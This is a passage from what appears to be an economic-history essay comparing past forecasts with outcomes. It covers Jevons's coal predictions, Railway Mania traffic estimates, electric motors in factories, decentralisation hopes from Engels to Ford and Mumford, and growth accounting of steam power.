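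Resilience's *Jevons' coal question* (2011) credits Jevons with correctly foreseeing the fate of the British coal industry. He was also right that Britain would lose its industrial lead. In 1862 Britain made more than four times as much pig iron as the United States, but by about 1890 the Americans had overtaken it. British coal output was still rising at the time, so a shortage of coal cannot have been the main reason. His argument that countries with large untouched coalfields would have an advantage does fit the American case.

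Jevons was mostly wrong about why coal would decline. Coal still supplied around 90 per cent of Britain's energy in 1950, according to Our World in Data, so the first part of the fall in output after 1913 probably came from lost exports and more economical use. The steep fall came after 1960, as oil, natural gas and later nuclear and renewable power replaced coal. Jevons had considered oil and rejected it. He called petroleum "the Essence of Coal" and pointed out that it cost about £15 a ton, when the best coal cost 9 shillings at the Newcastle docks. He thought that any additional oil would have to be distilled from coal, so using it would deplete the mines faster. He was judging the world's oil supply from a trade only a few years old.

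Lardner, whom Jevons attacked for raising false hopes, had made nearly the opposite mistakes. He badly understated how much coal Britain used, but he was closer to right in predicting that stronger sources of power would replace the steam engine long before the coal ran out. He expected those sources to be electricity and magnetism, though, and Jevons correctly objected that electricity only carries power supplied by another source.

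Jevons was even surer that Britain would never import coal, which he called "a commercial impossibility and absurdity". He calculated that the trade would need 1,200 ships as big as the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of his day, and that the coal would cost at least 40 shillings a ton on arrival. Since 2001, Britain has imported more coal than it has mined. Jevons had assumed that Britain would need as much coal as in the 1860s and have no other fuel, and by 2001 neither was true. British mines produced only 120 thousand tonnes in 2025, according to the government statistics in *DUKES 2026 Chapter 2* (2026). Most of the coal is still underground, as Jevons predicted in his preface, but mainly because it has so few buyers.

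### Guessing the traffic on the first railways

Railway promoters had to forecast demand for a service that did not exist. The merchants who planned the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in the 1820s wanted it to carry cotton, coal and other freight. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, a study of the railway booms, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010) found that an early prospectus did not mention passengers as a source of revenue. In another prospectus, the promoters expected the line to attract half of all stage-coach passengers.

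After the line opened in September 1830, nearly all the coach passengers switched to the trains, and many people who had never taken the coach rode them too. Freight did worse than the promoters expected, because the canal company lowered its charges to match the railway's and could deliver goods straight to the Manchester warehouses. By 1838 passengers provided about half of the revenue, a larger share than the promoters had expected. The railway cost two and a half times its first estimate of £510,000, but it was profitable from the start, as they had predicted.

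Other promoters learned quickly. The estimates for a line between Edinburgh and Glasgow, in thousands of pounds a year, changed within weeks of the Liverpool opening:

| Date of estimate | Passengers | Goods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 1830 | 17.6 | 43.2 |
| December 1830 | 48.0 | 35.8 |
| 1836 | 75.5 | 16.8 |
| 1838 | 82.6 | 41.6 |
| Actual, 1844–45 | 82.3 | 35.1 |

By 1838 promoters had a standard method for estimating revenue, which the London and Birmingham company had devised for its hearings in Parliament in 1832. They hired men called traffic takers, who watched the roads day and night for two weeks and counted the coaches. The traffic takers allowed about ten passengers for a four-horse coach and eight for a two-horse one. They doubled the total, because they expected the railway to create new travel, and multiplied it by the railway fare. For goods they counted only what already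 went by road and did not double it.

The historian M. C. Reed later compared the 1836 estimates for six large railways with their results in 1843, and Odlyzko added up the figures:

| | 1836 estimate | 1843 result | Result ÷ estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of building | £5.69 million | £11.60 million | 204% |
| Passenger revenue | £613,000 | £554,000 | 90% |
| Goods revenue | £433,000 | £287,000 | 66% |
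| Profit | £585,000 | £520,000 | 89% |
| Return on capital | 10.3% | 4.5% | 44% |

Total revenue was 20 per cent below forecast in 1843. Traffic was still growing, and Odlyzko estimates that by 1845 revenue was within 5 or 10 per cent of the forecasts. This is very accurate for a new technology, but he attributes it to errors that cancelled out. Far more people travelled than the traffic takers expected, but most of them made shorter journeys and paid less per mile. The engineers underestimated building costs with no offsetting error, which is why investors received less than half the promised return.

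Almost nobody noticed how accurate the revenue estimates had been. Railway directors liked to report that traffic had exceeded "the most sanguine expectations", but this was true only of passenger numbers, not passenger revenue. Investors therefore came to treat a traffic taker's estimate as a safe minimum.

### What investors in the Railway Mania had to believe

*This time is different* (Odlyzko 2010) shows that the railway boom of the mid-1830s was profitable for investors in the end, though it had looked foolish when share prices fell in 1837. By 1845 the average railway paid a dividend of 5 or 6 per cent and a few paid 10, while government bonds paid about 3. The sceptics who had warned against the railways of the 1830s had been wrong. Investors drew on this one recent case much as economists had drawn on the weaving boom.

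Parliament, which had to approve each line, authorised 805 miles of new railway in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. The country had about 2,400 miles in service in 1845. Spending on construction peaked at £44 million in 1847, about 7 per cent of national income. Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters all owned railway shares.

Odlyzko works out what these investors needed to happen. By the end of 1846 the companies already had enough projects under way to bring their total capital to at least £200 million by about 1850. Many investors hoped for 10 per cent a year. If running the trains took a third of revenue, which was an optimistic assumption, the sum is:

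profit needed = 10% of £200 million = £20 million

revenue needed = £20 million ÷ ⅔ = £30 million

Railway revenue was £6.1 million in 1845 and would have had to grow by more than 37 per cent a year for five years. The traffic takers' estimates were lower, but together they still implied revenue of at least £24 million by 1850 or 1851.

| Year | Miles open | Capital invested | Revenue | Revenue per mile |
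| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1845 | 2,441 | £88.5 million | £6.1 million | £2,499 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £245.8 million | £12.7 million | £1,918 |
| 1859 | 10,002 | £334.3 million | £24.4 million | £2,440 |

Railway revenue doubled by 1850, but capital nearly tripled. If working expenses took 42 per cent of revenue, as Lardner estimated in 1846, the return on capital in 1850 was about 3 per cent. The Brontës had most of their money in the York and North Midland Railway, which had paid 10 per cent for some years. Its shareholders set up a committee to find out what had gone wrong. The lines that Parliament had authorised before 1845 were earning 7.65 per cent after interest, compared with 4.15 per cent for the lines of 1845 and 0.07 per cent for those of 1846. Charlotte Brontë wrote that her shares, issued at £50, had once reached £120 and were now worth £20.

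The table also shows that revenue did reach the £24 million the traffic takers had forecast, but only in 1859, about eight years late, on a network close to the size they had assumed. Economic growth, which their method left out, made up the shortfall. By then, however, the companies had spent about £90 million more than the planned network was supposed to cost.

### Whether the error was visible at the time

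Odlyzko argues that investors could have found the mistake with public information. The statistician George Porter had used tax records to calculate that people travelled 358 million miles by stage-coach in England and Wales in 1834. The traffic takers' rule was to double coach travel and assume a fare of about 2 pence a mile. Applied nationally, the rule gives passenger revenue of about £6 million a year, and goods might have added £3 million. So the method that had worked in the 1830s could not justify more than about £9 million for the whole industry, however many lines it had. The traffic takers arrived at £24 million because they worked line by line, and when several companies planned to serve the same towns, each counted the same coaches.

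Lardner came very close to saying this in print. In the *Edinburgh Review* of October 1846 he calculated that 9,000 miles of railway would need revenue of £27 million a year to pay even 5 per cent, and that the number of passengers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. He called the subject curious and interesting but gave it only about 200 words of a 25,000-word article. Odlyzko has found only one British editor who seems to have noticed the passage. The article appeared after Parliament had authorised most of the lines, but before the heaviest year of spending.

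A good objection to Odlyzko's test is that the railways took £14.4 million in 1851, so an investor who relied on the £9 million ceiling would have underestimated revenue by more than a third. Odlyzko accepts this but replies that the ceiling was still a reason to question the promoters' sums. That is persuasive, because £9 million was much closer to the outcome than £24 million or £30 million. It is less persuasive as proof that investors were deluded, because they had to guess how fast traffic would grow on a fifteen-year-old technology, and those who expected rapid growth were right.

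James Morrison, a member of Parliament who opposed the Mania, forecast the growth of the railways well. He wrote in 1846 that within 20 or 30 years railway profits might equal the interest on the national debt, which was £28 million a year, and that this would take £560 million of capital earning 5 per cent. The capital reached £560 million in 1872 and the profits reached £28 million in 1875. Some enthusiasts forecast the size of the network nearly as well but expected it much too soon. One writer of the Mania wanted railways to replace most of the country's 27,000 miles of turnpike road, and thought this would happen in his own generation or the next. Great Britain and Ireland had almost 24,000 miles of railway by 1920.

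### What share prices reveal

A share price looks like a forecast that many people have backed with money, so it is tempting to read the Mania's prices as a record of what investors expected. The standard formula for a share whose dividend grows steadily is:

price = next year's dividend ÷ (return that buyers require − expected growth of the dividend)

Suppose a share sells for £250 and will pay a £10 dividend next year. Buyers may be content with a 5 per cent return and expect dividends to grow 1 per cent a year, or they may think railways are risky, want 6 per cent, and expect growth of 2 per cent. The price is the same in both cases, so we cannot infer their forecast from it.

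Changes in share prices are easier to interpret when we know what caused them. In August 1846 George Carr Glyn, the chairman of the London and North Western Railway, told shareholders that he personally doubted whether the company could keep paying its usual dividend once it had finished its new lines. The shares fell from about 235 to 223 in two days, so many buyers had evidently been counting on the old dividend of 10 per cent. But the fall was only 5 per cent, as we would expect if buyers now thought the dividend would settle at about 9½ per cent, or if some of them had already doubted that 10 per cent would last.

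Other economists have used statistical tests to defend the investors. They found that dividends, growth and risk explain railway share prices throughout the Mania, and concluded that a bubble did not cause the rise and fall. This is evidence against the idea that prices had lost all contact with the companies' earnings, since dividends were rising in 1845 and prices rose with them. But it doesn't answer Odlyzko's argument, because prices can follow current dividends closely while buyers fail to ask what will happen to those dividends when the network triples. The tests also depend on companies that already paid dividends. New schemes had none, and people who bought into them paid only a deposit at first. Many meant to sell before the company asked for the rest, so the price they paid depended more on what they expected other buyers to pay within weeks than on the traffic they expected in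 1850.

Share prices also don't measure what a technology is worth to the people who use it. A crowded railway with low fares can be good for its passengers even if it is bad for its owners. *The Economist* wrote in 1855 that the railways were an honour to the country but that "commercially, they are great failures". Some people now defend bubbles by arguing that Britain got its railways even though the Mania's investors lost money. Tim Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, put this argument to Odlyzko and to the financial historians William Quinn and John Turner, who were less positive. Contemporaries already complained that the network was inefficient, with rival lines and branches that never paid. Odlyzko (2016) doubts that a government plan would have done better, because few people in the 1840s had correct ideas about growth and the planners would probably have made the same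 mistakes. Investors soon put money into railways again. Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, finds that a second boom added about as many miles as the first.

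## Engineers' and reformers' forecasts of electric power, checked against factory records

Forecasters disagreed about what electric power was for, whereas railway promoters had agreed on a railway's purpose and argued about how much traffic a line would carry. In the 1880s and 1890s most factory owners saw electricity as a cheaper way to do the steam engine's job, while a few engineers came to think that motors would change how a factory worked. Reformers as different as Friedrich Engels and Henry Ford thought electricity would break up big factories and reduce crowding in cities.

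### Saving coal

Louis Bell's 1891 forecast for large factories depended on cheap power from a distance, and he treated electricity as a way of getting power to the factory. He reported that small users could already save money by buying current, because small steam engines burned much more coal per horsepower than large ones. Later that year the mechanical engineer H. C. Spaulding pointed out that wires could also carry power around inside the building. He wanted owners to arrange machines in groups, each group with its own motor and a short shaft, because long shafts lost power to friction and had to turn all day however few machines were running. Devine found estimates from the period that shafting used between a third and three-quarters of an engine's power.

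Salesmen promised to cut coal bills by 20 to 60 per cent. Devine puts the typical saving at 20 to 25 per cent, and fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of producing anything. The most that such a saving could take off total cost was therefore:

25% of 3% = 0.75%

Factory owners who expected electricity to save them little on coal were right. Many replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts that drove their machines.

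The sceptics had a better case against giving every machine its own motor. Suppose ten lathes each need 5 horsepower at their busiest but less than 1 on average. One shared 10-horsepower motor can drive them all, while separate motors would need a total of 50 horsepower. Separate motors often needed five to seven times the capacity of a shared one, and in the 1890s most engineers recommended them only for the largest machines. In 1926 F. H. Penney of General Electric still defended shared motors for many jobs, although he thought most new installations used separate motors.

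### More output from the same floor

By 1895 some engineers thought saving coal was a minor reason to install electric motors. Oberlin Smith told the American Institute of Electrical Engineers that year that a difference of 5 or even 20 per cent in power was of "very little importance" compared with a workshop's total expenses. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have put in motors even if the motors had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

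Advocates of electric power valued the freedom to put machines wherever the work needed them, and the clear space overhead. The US Government Printing Office fitted forty more presses into the same building. One speaker in 1895 predicted that small electric cranes would greatly speed up work, because men often spent longer getting a heavy piece into and out of a machine than the machine spent cutting it. This forecast was right about both the effect and the reason, and by 1912 an engineer wrote that the value of headroom for cranes was too well known to need comment.

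F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, made the most precise claim. Summarising manufacturers' reports in 1901, he said that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent or more "with the same floor space, machinery, and number of workmen". Crocker had helped to found a company that made motors, and manufacturers who had gained from motors were probably keener to report than those who had not. His figure therefore needs an independent check, which became possible only when economists assembled records from individual factories and counties.

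Charles Day's 1904 discussion of electric motors for machine tools, in the *Journal of the Franklin Institute*, shows well what engineers then expected. Most observers thought that nearly every large tool would eventually have its own motor. G. S. Dunn was "perfectly confident" that even very small machines soon would. F. B. Duncan warned that there would be no lasting progress until manufacturers completely redesigned their machine tools around the motor. Devine concluded from Day's discussion that the gains were not automatic and that someone had to plan how to use the motors. Dunn was right about the direction, but separate motors became the usual arrangement only in the 1920s, fifteen to twenty years later. Duncan had identified one reason for the delay. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend.

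### North Carolina factories, 1905–1926

Because the US government destroyed the census records of individual factories for these years, economists had to work from totals for whole industries or cities. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, instead used factories' reports to North Carolina's Department of Labor and Printing. These cover 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926, and a large sample of factories in other industries from 1915. The share of cotton mills that used electricity rose from 5 per cent in 1905 to 83 per cent in 1926.

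Electrified mills produced about 13 per cent more per worker than other mills, but this could be because better managers bought motors first. To account for this, Damron compared the change at each mill before and after it adopted electricity with the change over the same years at mills that did not switch.

| Outcome | Change when a cotton mill electrified |
| --- | --- |
| Output | +14% |
| Output per worker | +11% |
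| Total factor productivity | +9% |
| Number of workers | no clear change |
| Horsepower per worker | +13% |
| Spindles per worker | +7% |
| Highest daily wage, men | +5% |
| Highest daily wage, women | +3% |
| Lowest daily wage, men or women | no clear change |

Total factor productivity rose almost as much as output per worker, so the extra horsepower and spindles explain only a little of the gain. Mills did not run more night shifts after electrifying or move to more valuable cloth. Damron concludes that they must have rearranged their machines, as the engineers had recommended. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11 per cent more per worker than mills with none, while mills that kept steam or water power alongside their motors did hardly any better than those without motors. But Damron made that comparison between different mills, without the before-and-after check,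 and the state never asked owners how they had laid out their floors, so the explanation is a plausible inference.

In other industries the gaps were much larger. Damron's text gives electrified factories an advantage of about 30 per cent in output per worker and 16 per cent in pay, but the coefficients in the paper's table imply 72 and 48 per cent. Much of the difference had other causes. The table's figures fall to 48 and 30 per cent when Damron allows for factory size, capital, horsepower and the share of women in the workforce. When Damron followed 1,140 factories from 1915 to 1920 and compared each with itself over time, the gains were 25 per cent in output per worker and 17 per cent in pay.

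The estimate of 25 per cent is in the middle of Crocker's range, but its margin of error runs from about 6 to 46 per cent. The share of these factories with electricity rose only from 24 to 36 per cent in the five years, so the estimate depends on roughly 140 factories that switched. For the cotton mills the margin is about 3 to 19 per cent, which makes Crocker's figure slightly too high. He was right that the gains did not require more workers, at least in cotton. The forecast of output therefore holds up well, considering that engineers made it.

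Before-and-after comparisons still have weaknesses. If a mill hired a better manager and bought motors in the same year, Damron's method attributes the effects of both to the motors. If electrified mills won orders from their neighbours, the state as a whole gained less than those mills did. North Carolina also had an unusual number of new cotton mills.

Damron had no figures for what it cost to switch, but the pattern of adoption suggests why many owners waited. Steam-powered mills were about 8 percentage points more likely than water-powered mills to electrify by the next report, presumably because water power was already cheap to run. Large mills, which could spread the cost over more cloth, electrified sooner. In other industries in 1915, corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than factories with a single owner, but the gap falls to 3 points for factories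 in the same industry with the same capital. Factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity than distant ones, but those 30 to 70 kilometres away were not. Even among the 136 cotton mills that opened after 1919, 19 did without it. Three of those had moved into old factories and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity, so the condition in Bell's forecast still mattered a generation later.

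### Water power and American industry, 1890–1940

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, used the same dependence on dams to measure the effect of electricity across the whole country. They collected census figures for 142 industries in 134 urban areas, which together made up between a third and a half of American manufacturing. They reasoned that cheap electricity should help industries that used a lot of power more than those that used little, mainly near hydroelectric plants.

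Suppose that between 1890 and 1920 output per worker near a dam rises 60 per cent in flour milling, which needs a lot of power, and 40 per cent in clothing. Far from any dam, the increases are 45 and 35 per cent. The gap between the two trades is 20 points near the dam and 10 points elsewhere, so the estimated effect of electricity is the difference, 10 points. The calculation removes gains that both trades made near dams, for example because rivers made transport cheap, and gains that milling made everywhere.

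Where there was a hydroelectric plant within 70 kilometres, output per worker rose about 4 per cent more by 1900 in an industry that used a lot of power than in one that used little. The difference was about 11 per cent by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. There was no such difference in 1880, before factories had electricity, which supports the method. The 1900 figure is less reliable, because electric motors supplied very little of American factory power then, and because Fiszbein and colleagues took the positions of the dams from a 1912 map. When they used only the 44 stations that existed in 1900, the estimates became much noisier, though they still found gains by 1920.

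Electricity's effect on jobs depended on the size of an industry's firms. Where firms were small in 1890, output and employment both grew strongly after electricity arrived, and output per worker did not clearly rise until 1940. Where firms were already large, output per worker rose quickly and employment grew little or not at all. Fiszbein and colleagues suggest that large firms faced less competition and could keep the gains as profit instead of cutting prices to sell more. The researchers had no data on prices or profit margins, so they used average firm size as a proxy for competition.

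The two studies disagree about how electrification affected skilled and unskilled workers. Fiszbein and colleagues found that it reduced the share of craftsmen in the workforce and increased the share of low-skilled production workers. Some inventors had promised this. An 1899 patent for a glass-making machine, for example, claimed to "dispense with a number of skilled workmen". Damron, however, found that the best-paid workers in the cotton mills gained while the lowest-paid did not, and thinks that motors reduced the need for unskilled labour to move materials. The economist Harry Jerome had thought the same about unskilled work in 1934, and estimated that handling materials took more than 20 per cent of an average factory's wage bill.

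Both findings could be correct. Damron's mills reported only their highest and lowest daily wages, so a mill could have paid its best workers more while employing fewer of them. The census lists occupations but not wages. In both studies, labour's share of income tended to fall in electrified industries. But the decline is statistically clear only in 1920 in the national study, and it is not clear among the North Carolina factories that Damron followed over time.

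The national study cannot measure electricity's total effect on the economy. Its method cancels out any benefit that reached every industry in a city equally, such as better lighting. It also compares places with one another, so if firms that used a lot of power moved to the dams from elsewhere, that would count as a gain near the dams even if the country as a whole gained nothing.

### The prediction that electricity would break up the city

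Unlike the engineers, who focused on the inside of the factory, some forecasters considered how electricity would affect its location. On 1 March 1883, about a year after the first public power stations opened in London and New York, Engels wrote to Eduard Bernstein, the editor of a German socialist newspaper, about the French engineer Marcel Deprez, who had sent high-voltage current a long way along ordinary telegraph wire. In *Letter to Eduard Bernstein, February 27, 1883*, Engels concluded that this discovery "frees industry for good from virtually all local limitations" and would let it use even the remotest water power. He admitted that towns might benefit first, but thought electricity would eventually do more than anything else to remove the division between town and country. He also expected production to grow beyond the control of the capitalists, which linked the new technology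 to the revolution he had been predicting since 1845.

The reasoning was sound as far as it went. A large steam engine produced power more cheaply than a small one, and shafts and belts could not carry that power far. Workers therefore had to come to the engine, and the engine had to be near coal or customers. An electric motor could be as small as the job required, and a wire could take power to a village as easily as to a city. Electricity therefore seemed likely to move industry out of the factory towns that had grown up around steam engines.

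The Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin made the most careful version of the argument. He described how factories had left the countryside for places where fuel was cheap and sales were easy, but in *Small Industries and Industrial Villages (Continued)*, an 1898 chapter, he denied that they had won because of cheaper power. Sheffield's cutlers already had cheap power, because they rented tiny workshops in buildings with a central engine. He thought the large firm's main advantage was in buying materials and selling goods, because a lone craftsman was at the mercy of wholesale dealers. Cooperatives could remove that disadvantage, and electric transmission would remove whatever advantage large firms still had from their engines. He agreed that hand weaving of cheap cloth would die out, but he expected small workshops to last in trades that depended on taste or constant new designs, such as toys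 and instruments. He pointed to Swiss villages where waterfalls already supplied power to people's homes.

Few contemporaries checked their own forecasts, but Kropotkin did so in the preface to the 1912 edition of *Fields, Factories and Workshops*. He reported that electric power had given small industries "a new impulse", both in villages with water power and in cities where the lighting stations sold current during the day. The factory inspectors' reports and censuses he used did show that small firms were surviving. In Belgium in 1896, for example, nearly half of industrial workers were in establishments with fewer than fifty people, excluding the mines and people who worked alone or with their families. But he had originally claimed more than the survival of small firms beside large ones, and many of these firms had existed before electricity.

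American enthusiasm for electric power peaked in the 1920s. Gifford Pinchot, the governor of Pennsylvania, proposed in 1925 to build giant power stations at the coal mines and send the current across the state. According to Invention & Technology's *The Industrial Revolution That Never Came*, he told the state's General Assembly that electricity would reverse the concentration of industry and the growth of slums, and give every worker better pay and more leisure. Joseph Hart, a professor who helped edit the social-science magazine *The Survey*, blamed steam, the "great centralizer", for tearing people from their roots, and thought electricity would let them go back.

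Henry Ford put money into moving factory work to the countryside. By 1924 he had small plants at old mills and dams along the Rouge River near Detroit, where farm workers could take time off for planting and harvest. Seventeen men at Nankin made screws and carburettor parts, 25 mechanics at Plymouth made taps and dies, 150 women at Phoenix made generator parts and 350 men at Northville made valves. Ford thought that no factory should need more than 500 to 1,000 workers. He also offered to take over a government dam at Muscle Shoals in Alabama, and one newspaper reported that he planned a city 75 miles long beside the river. He described the city as a chain of small towns. The government turned down his offer. Unlike Engels, Ford distrusted long-distance wires and thought that streams carried power better.

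The critic Lewis Mumford gave the prediction its best-known form in *Technics and Civilization* (1934). He thought electricity, together with the car, the radio and the telephone, could allow balanced regions to replace congested cities. He also thought small automatic plants run by a few highly trained technicians would replace the big assembly line, and that manufacturing might even return to the farmhouse. He expected industrial power to move towards countries in Asia, Africa and South America with plenty of water power.

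### What happened to factory size and location

Very large factories and crowded cities survived, and electricity helped both. Devine notes that detailed accounts of very large factory buildings, including General Electric's works at Schenectady and a seven-storey building in Providence, began to appear as electric drive spread. Shafts had limited the size and shape of a building, and wires removed that limit. Reformers valued electricity because it could deliver power anywhere in any amount, but this was just as useful to someone who wanted a bigger factory. The North Carolina mills did not hire more or fewer people when they electrified, but the larger mills electrified first.

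The national figures seem to fit Kropotkin's forecast better than Ford's or Mumford's. Fiszbein and colleagues found that after electricity arrived, the number of firms rose in places and trades where firms had been small, and fell where they had been large. Electricity seems to have strengthened the existing pattern, which fits Kropotkin's view that small firms would last in some trades and disappear in others.

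The weakest step in the reformers' argument was the assumption that power was what kept production in big factories. Fuel was at most about 3 per cent of the cost of production, so even paying twice as much for it would rarely have decided whether a small workshop survived. Kropotkin had seen this, which is why he wanted cooperatives as well as motors. Ford did not have to find buyers for the parts his village plants made, because they went to his own assembly lines. He claimed that the plants' costs were lower than at his main works, but according to Invention & Technology they would probably have shown a loss if he had counted unused property and unfinished projects. The four plants whose workforce is known employed 542 people in total.

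Electricity also had uses in cities that the reformers had overlooked. Lifts and electric light made tall buildings practical, and underground trains brought in more workers. Long-distance lines were supposed to move industry out to the waterfalls, but instead they brought hydroelectric power into the cities. Supplying farms was much less profitable, and only about 10 per cent of American farms had electricity in 1930. Invention & Technology adds that the owners of city property and large factories had every reason to use the new technology to protect their holdings, and the power to do so.

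For more than sixty years after Engels's letter predicted that electricity would free industry from "virtually all local limitations", some places still had an advantage, though cheap power had changed which ones. The benefits in North Carolina stopped about 30 kilometres from a dam, and those in the national study stopped at about 70. Even in 1947, manufacturers more than 70 kilometres from one of the 1912 dams paid about a cent more per kilowatt-hour, a difference equal to roughly half the average price.

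The cotton industry came closest to what the reformers wanted. It moved from New England to the South, and by 1929 North Carolina's cotton mills bought 77 per cent of their power from electricity companies, compared with 41 per cent in Massachusetts. But the new mills were ordinary factories, and low Southern wages had begun drawing the industry there before the power lines existed.

Parts of the prediction later came true through other means. The federal Rural Electrification Administration, which Pinchot's ally Morris Cooke later headed, took electricity to farms that private companies had passed over. After 1945 many American factories and millions of families moved from city centres to suburbs by car and lorry, but few of them took up farming. Mumford had named the car as one of the causes. Asia became the world's largest manufacturing region, as he expected, but it relied mainly on coal,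 the fuel whose age he had thought was ending.

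## Growth accounting and the delay before productivity rose

Crocker's 1901 claim that motors raised a factory's output by 20 or 30 per cent held up fairly well in North Carolina. But a gain in some factories does little for national productivity until most factories share it, and neither steam nor electricity raised national productivity much until decades after the first successful machines. Economic historians measure this delay with growth accounting, which they can adapt to isolate the growth that came from a single technology.

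### Measuring steam's part in growth

In its basic form, growth accounting treats all capital alike. To single out steam, Crafts separated steam engines from all other capital and counted two ways in which they could raise output per worker. Employers could give each worker more steam power, or they could get the same power at a lower cost:

steam's contribution = (steam engines' share of national income × growth of steam power per worker) + yearly saving from cheaper steam power, as a share of national income

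The first part relies on the assumption that an engine earned its owner roughly what it added to output. If all the engines in the country earned 2.2 per cent of national income, then 1 per cent more engine power would add about 0.022 per cent to output. Between 1870 and 1910 engines did earn about that share, and steam horsepower per worker grew 3.9 per cent a year:

2.2% × 3.9% = 0.09 percentage points a year

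For the second part, Crafts took the yearly cost of a horsepower in a Lancashire mill, which fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. He multiplied the £3.9 saving by 9.66 million horsepower to get £37.7 million, which was 1.84 per cent of national income, or 0.05 points a year over forty years. Including this saving, stationary engines contributed 0.14 points a year to the growth of output per worker.

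Crafts made similar calculations for railways in 2003 and added steamships when he published the paper in 2004. The table's steamship figures are the difference between the 2003 and 2004 totals.

| Percentage points a year | 1760–1800 | 1800–30 | 1830–50 | 1850–70 | 1870–1910 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stationary engines | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Railways | – | – | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
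| Steamships | – | – | – | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| All steam | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Steam added 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1800 and 1830, or only 0.6 per cent in total. Between 1850 and 1870 it added 0.41 points a year, or more than 8 per cent in total. Most of steam's contribution before 1870 came from railways, whose capital per worker grew almost 23 per cent a year in the two decades that included the Mania. Shareholders such as the Brontës lost money on much of that capital, but it still raised output.

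Growth accounting cannot measure how much slower growth would have been without steam. Robert Fogel, an economic historian who studied American railways, argued that investors would have put their money into something else and earned a normal return. By his reasoning, only the saving from cheaper power should count, which would cut the contribution of stationary engines after 1870 from 0.14 points to 0.05.

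The estimates also leave out spillovers, which are gains to people who did not pay for the engines. Crafts thinks these were negligible before 1850. Inventors had designed the main textile machines for other kinds of power, and canals had already allowed Manchester and Birmingham to grow. Spillovers may have been larger after the American Corliss engine reached Britain in 1861. It ran more steadily, burned less coal and made bigger works practical. Neither correction would place steam's largest contribution before 1850.

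### Why steam took so long

Watt's low-pressure engine burned about 12.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, less than half of what the older Newcomen engines needed. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century and to 2 pounds early in the twentieth. The cost of steam power in the textile districts hardly fell between Watt's time and the 1830s. Crafts puts the yearly cost of a horsepower in a mill near Manchester at £20 8s in both 1800 and 1830. It then fell to £13 8s by 1850, £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910.

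Engineers had known about high-pressure steam for decades. Arthur Woolf built high-pressure engines early in the century for the tin mines of Cornwall, where coal was very expensive. Lancashire mill owners had cheap coal and so less reason to want them, and high pressure needed stronger boilers. It began to pay in textile mills only after the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s. Scientists did not explain why it saved so much coal until around 1850, and engineers then put far more effort into it.

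The gains from steam came even later in shipping, because the coal for a long voyage took up space that could have held cargo. A steamship first crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam in 1838, but in 1870 the longest profitable steam voyage was still about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s steamships could carry goods profitably from Britain to the Far East.

Steam also reached few parts of the economy. Farms, shops and domestic service hardly used it. Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, show that the industries that modernised made up 29 per cent of the British economy between 1780 and 1860 and produced 65 per cent of its total factor productivity growth. Cotton textiles alone produced 26 per cent.

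Between 1800 and 1830 steam horsepower per worker grew 3.9 per cent a year, the same rate as after 1870. But income from engines was then only 0.4 per cent of national income, so the extra power added less than 0.02 percentage points a year to growth. Someone who watched only the number of engines would have expected much faster progress. A new technology can spread quickly for a long time before it is big enough to affect the national figures.

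Jevons published *The Coal Question* in 1865, during the two decades when steam contributed most to growth. The spread of high-pressure engines fits his argument that saving fuel can increase the total amount burned. If the typical engine burned coal at Watt's rate in 1830 and at the high-pressure rate in 1870, coal use per horsepower fell 60 per cent. Total steam horsepower rose about thirteenfold, so steam engines would have burned about five times as much coal overall.

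Crafts put the lag at about 80 years in 2003 and about a hundred in the 2004 version, although the peak was the same in both. The twenty years when steam contributed most to productivity growth, 1850 to 1870, began 81 years after Watt's patent of 1769 and ended 101 years after it.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Devine describes how one steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines in a typical American factory of the 1880s. Metal shafts about three inches thick hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts linked them to shorter shafts, and more belts linked those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Belts also ran between floors through holes in the ceilings. Fire could spread through the holes, so some owners enclosed the belts in expensive towers. Workers in a large plant had to fill thousands of oilers every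 day, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

The first electrified factories kept these long shafts. Few still had them by the end of the First World War, though one shoe factory in Maine used them until 1962.

Factories next adopted group drive, the arrangement of motors and short shafts that Spaulding had recommended. By 1892 General Electric's works at Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in some forty workshops. The following year a new cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, asked for bids to bring in power from the river. Two manufacturers proposed large motors to turn the mill's main shafts. S. B. Paine, a General Electric salesman, proposed seventeen motors of 65 horsepower, each driving its own group of machines. The motors would hang from the ceiling, taking up no floor space, and run on alternating current, so they would not throw sparks into air full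 of lint. The owners accepted Paine's bid, although it was the most expensive.

The final step, unit drive, gave each machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. Engineers worried about the cost of so much motor capacity and about speed. Alternating-current motors were cheaper, lighter and simpler than direct-current motors, but they ran at only one speed, and many machines needed several. In 1901 many engineers thought that solving this problem would bring them closer to the "ideal workshop" with a motor on every tool.

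In 1904 an engineer named H. B. Emerson observed that the problem of varying machine speeds was already shrinking, because manufacturers were buying specialised machines that did the same job week after week and needed little change of speed. His observation was a good guide to what happened next. Devine cannot tell whether the cheap motors encouraged specialisation or followed it.

### Factories that were too good to scrap

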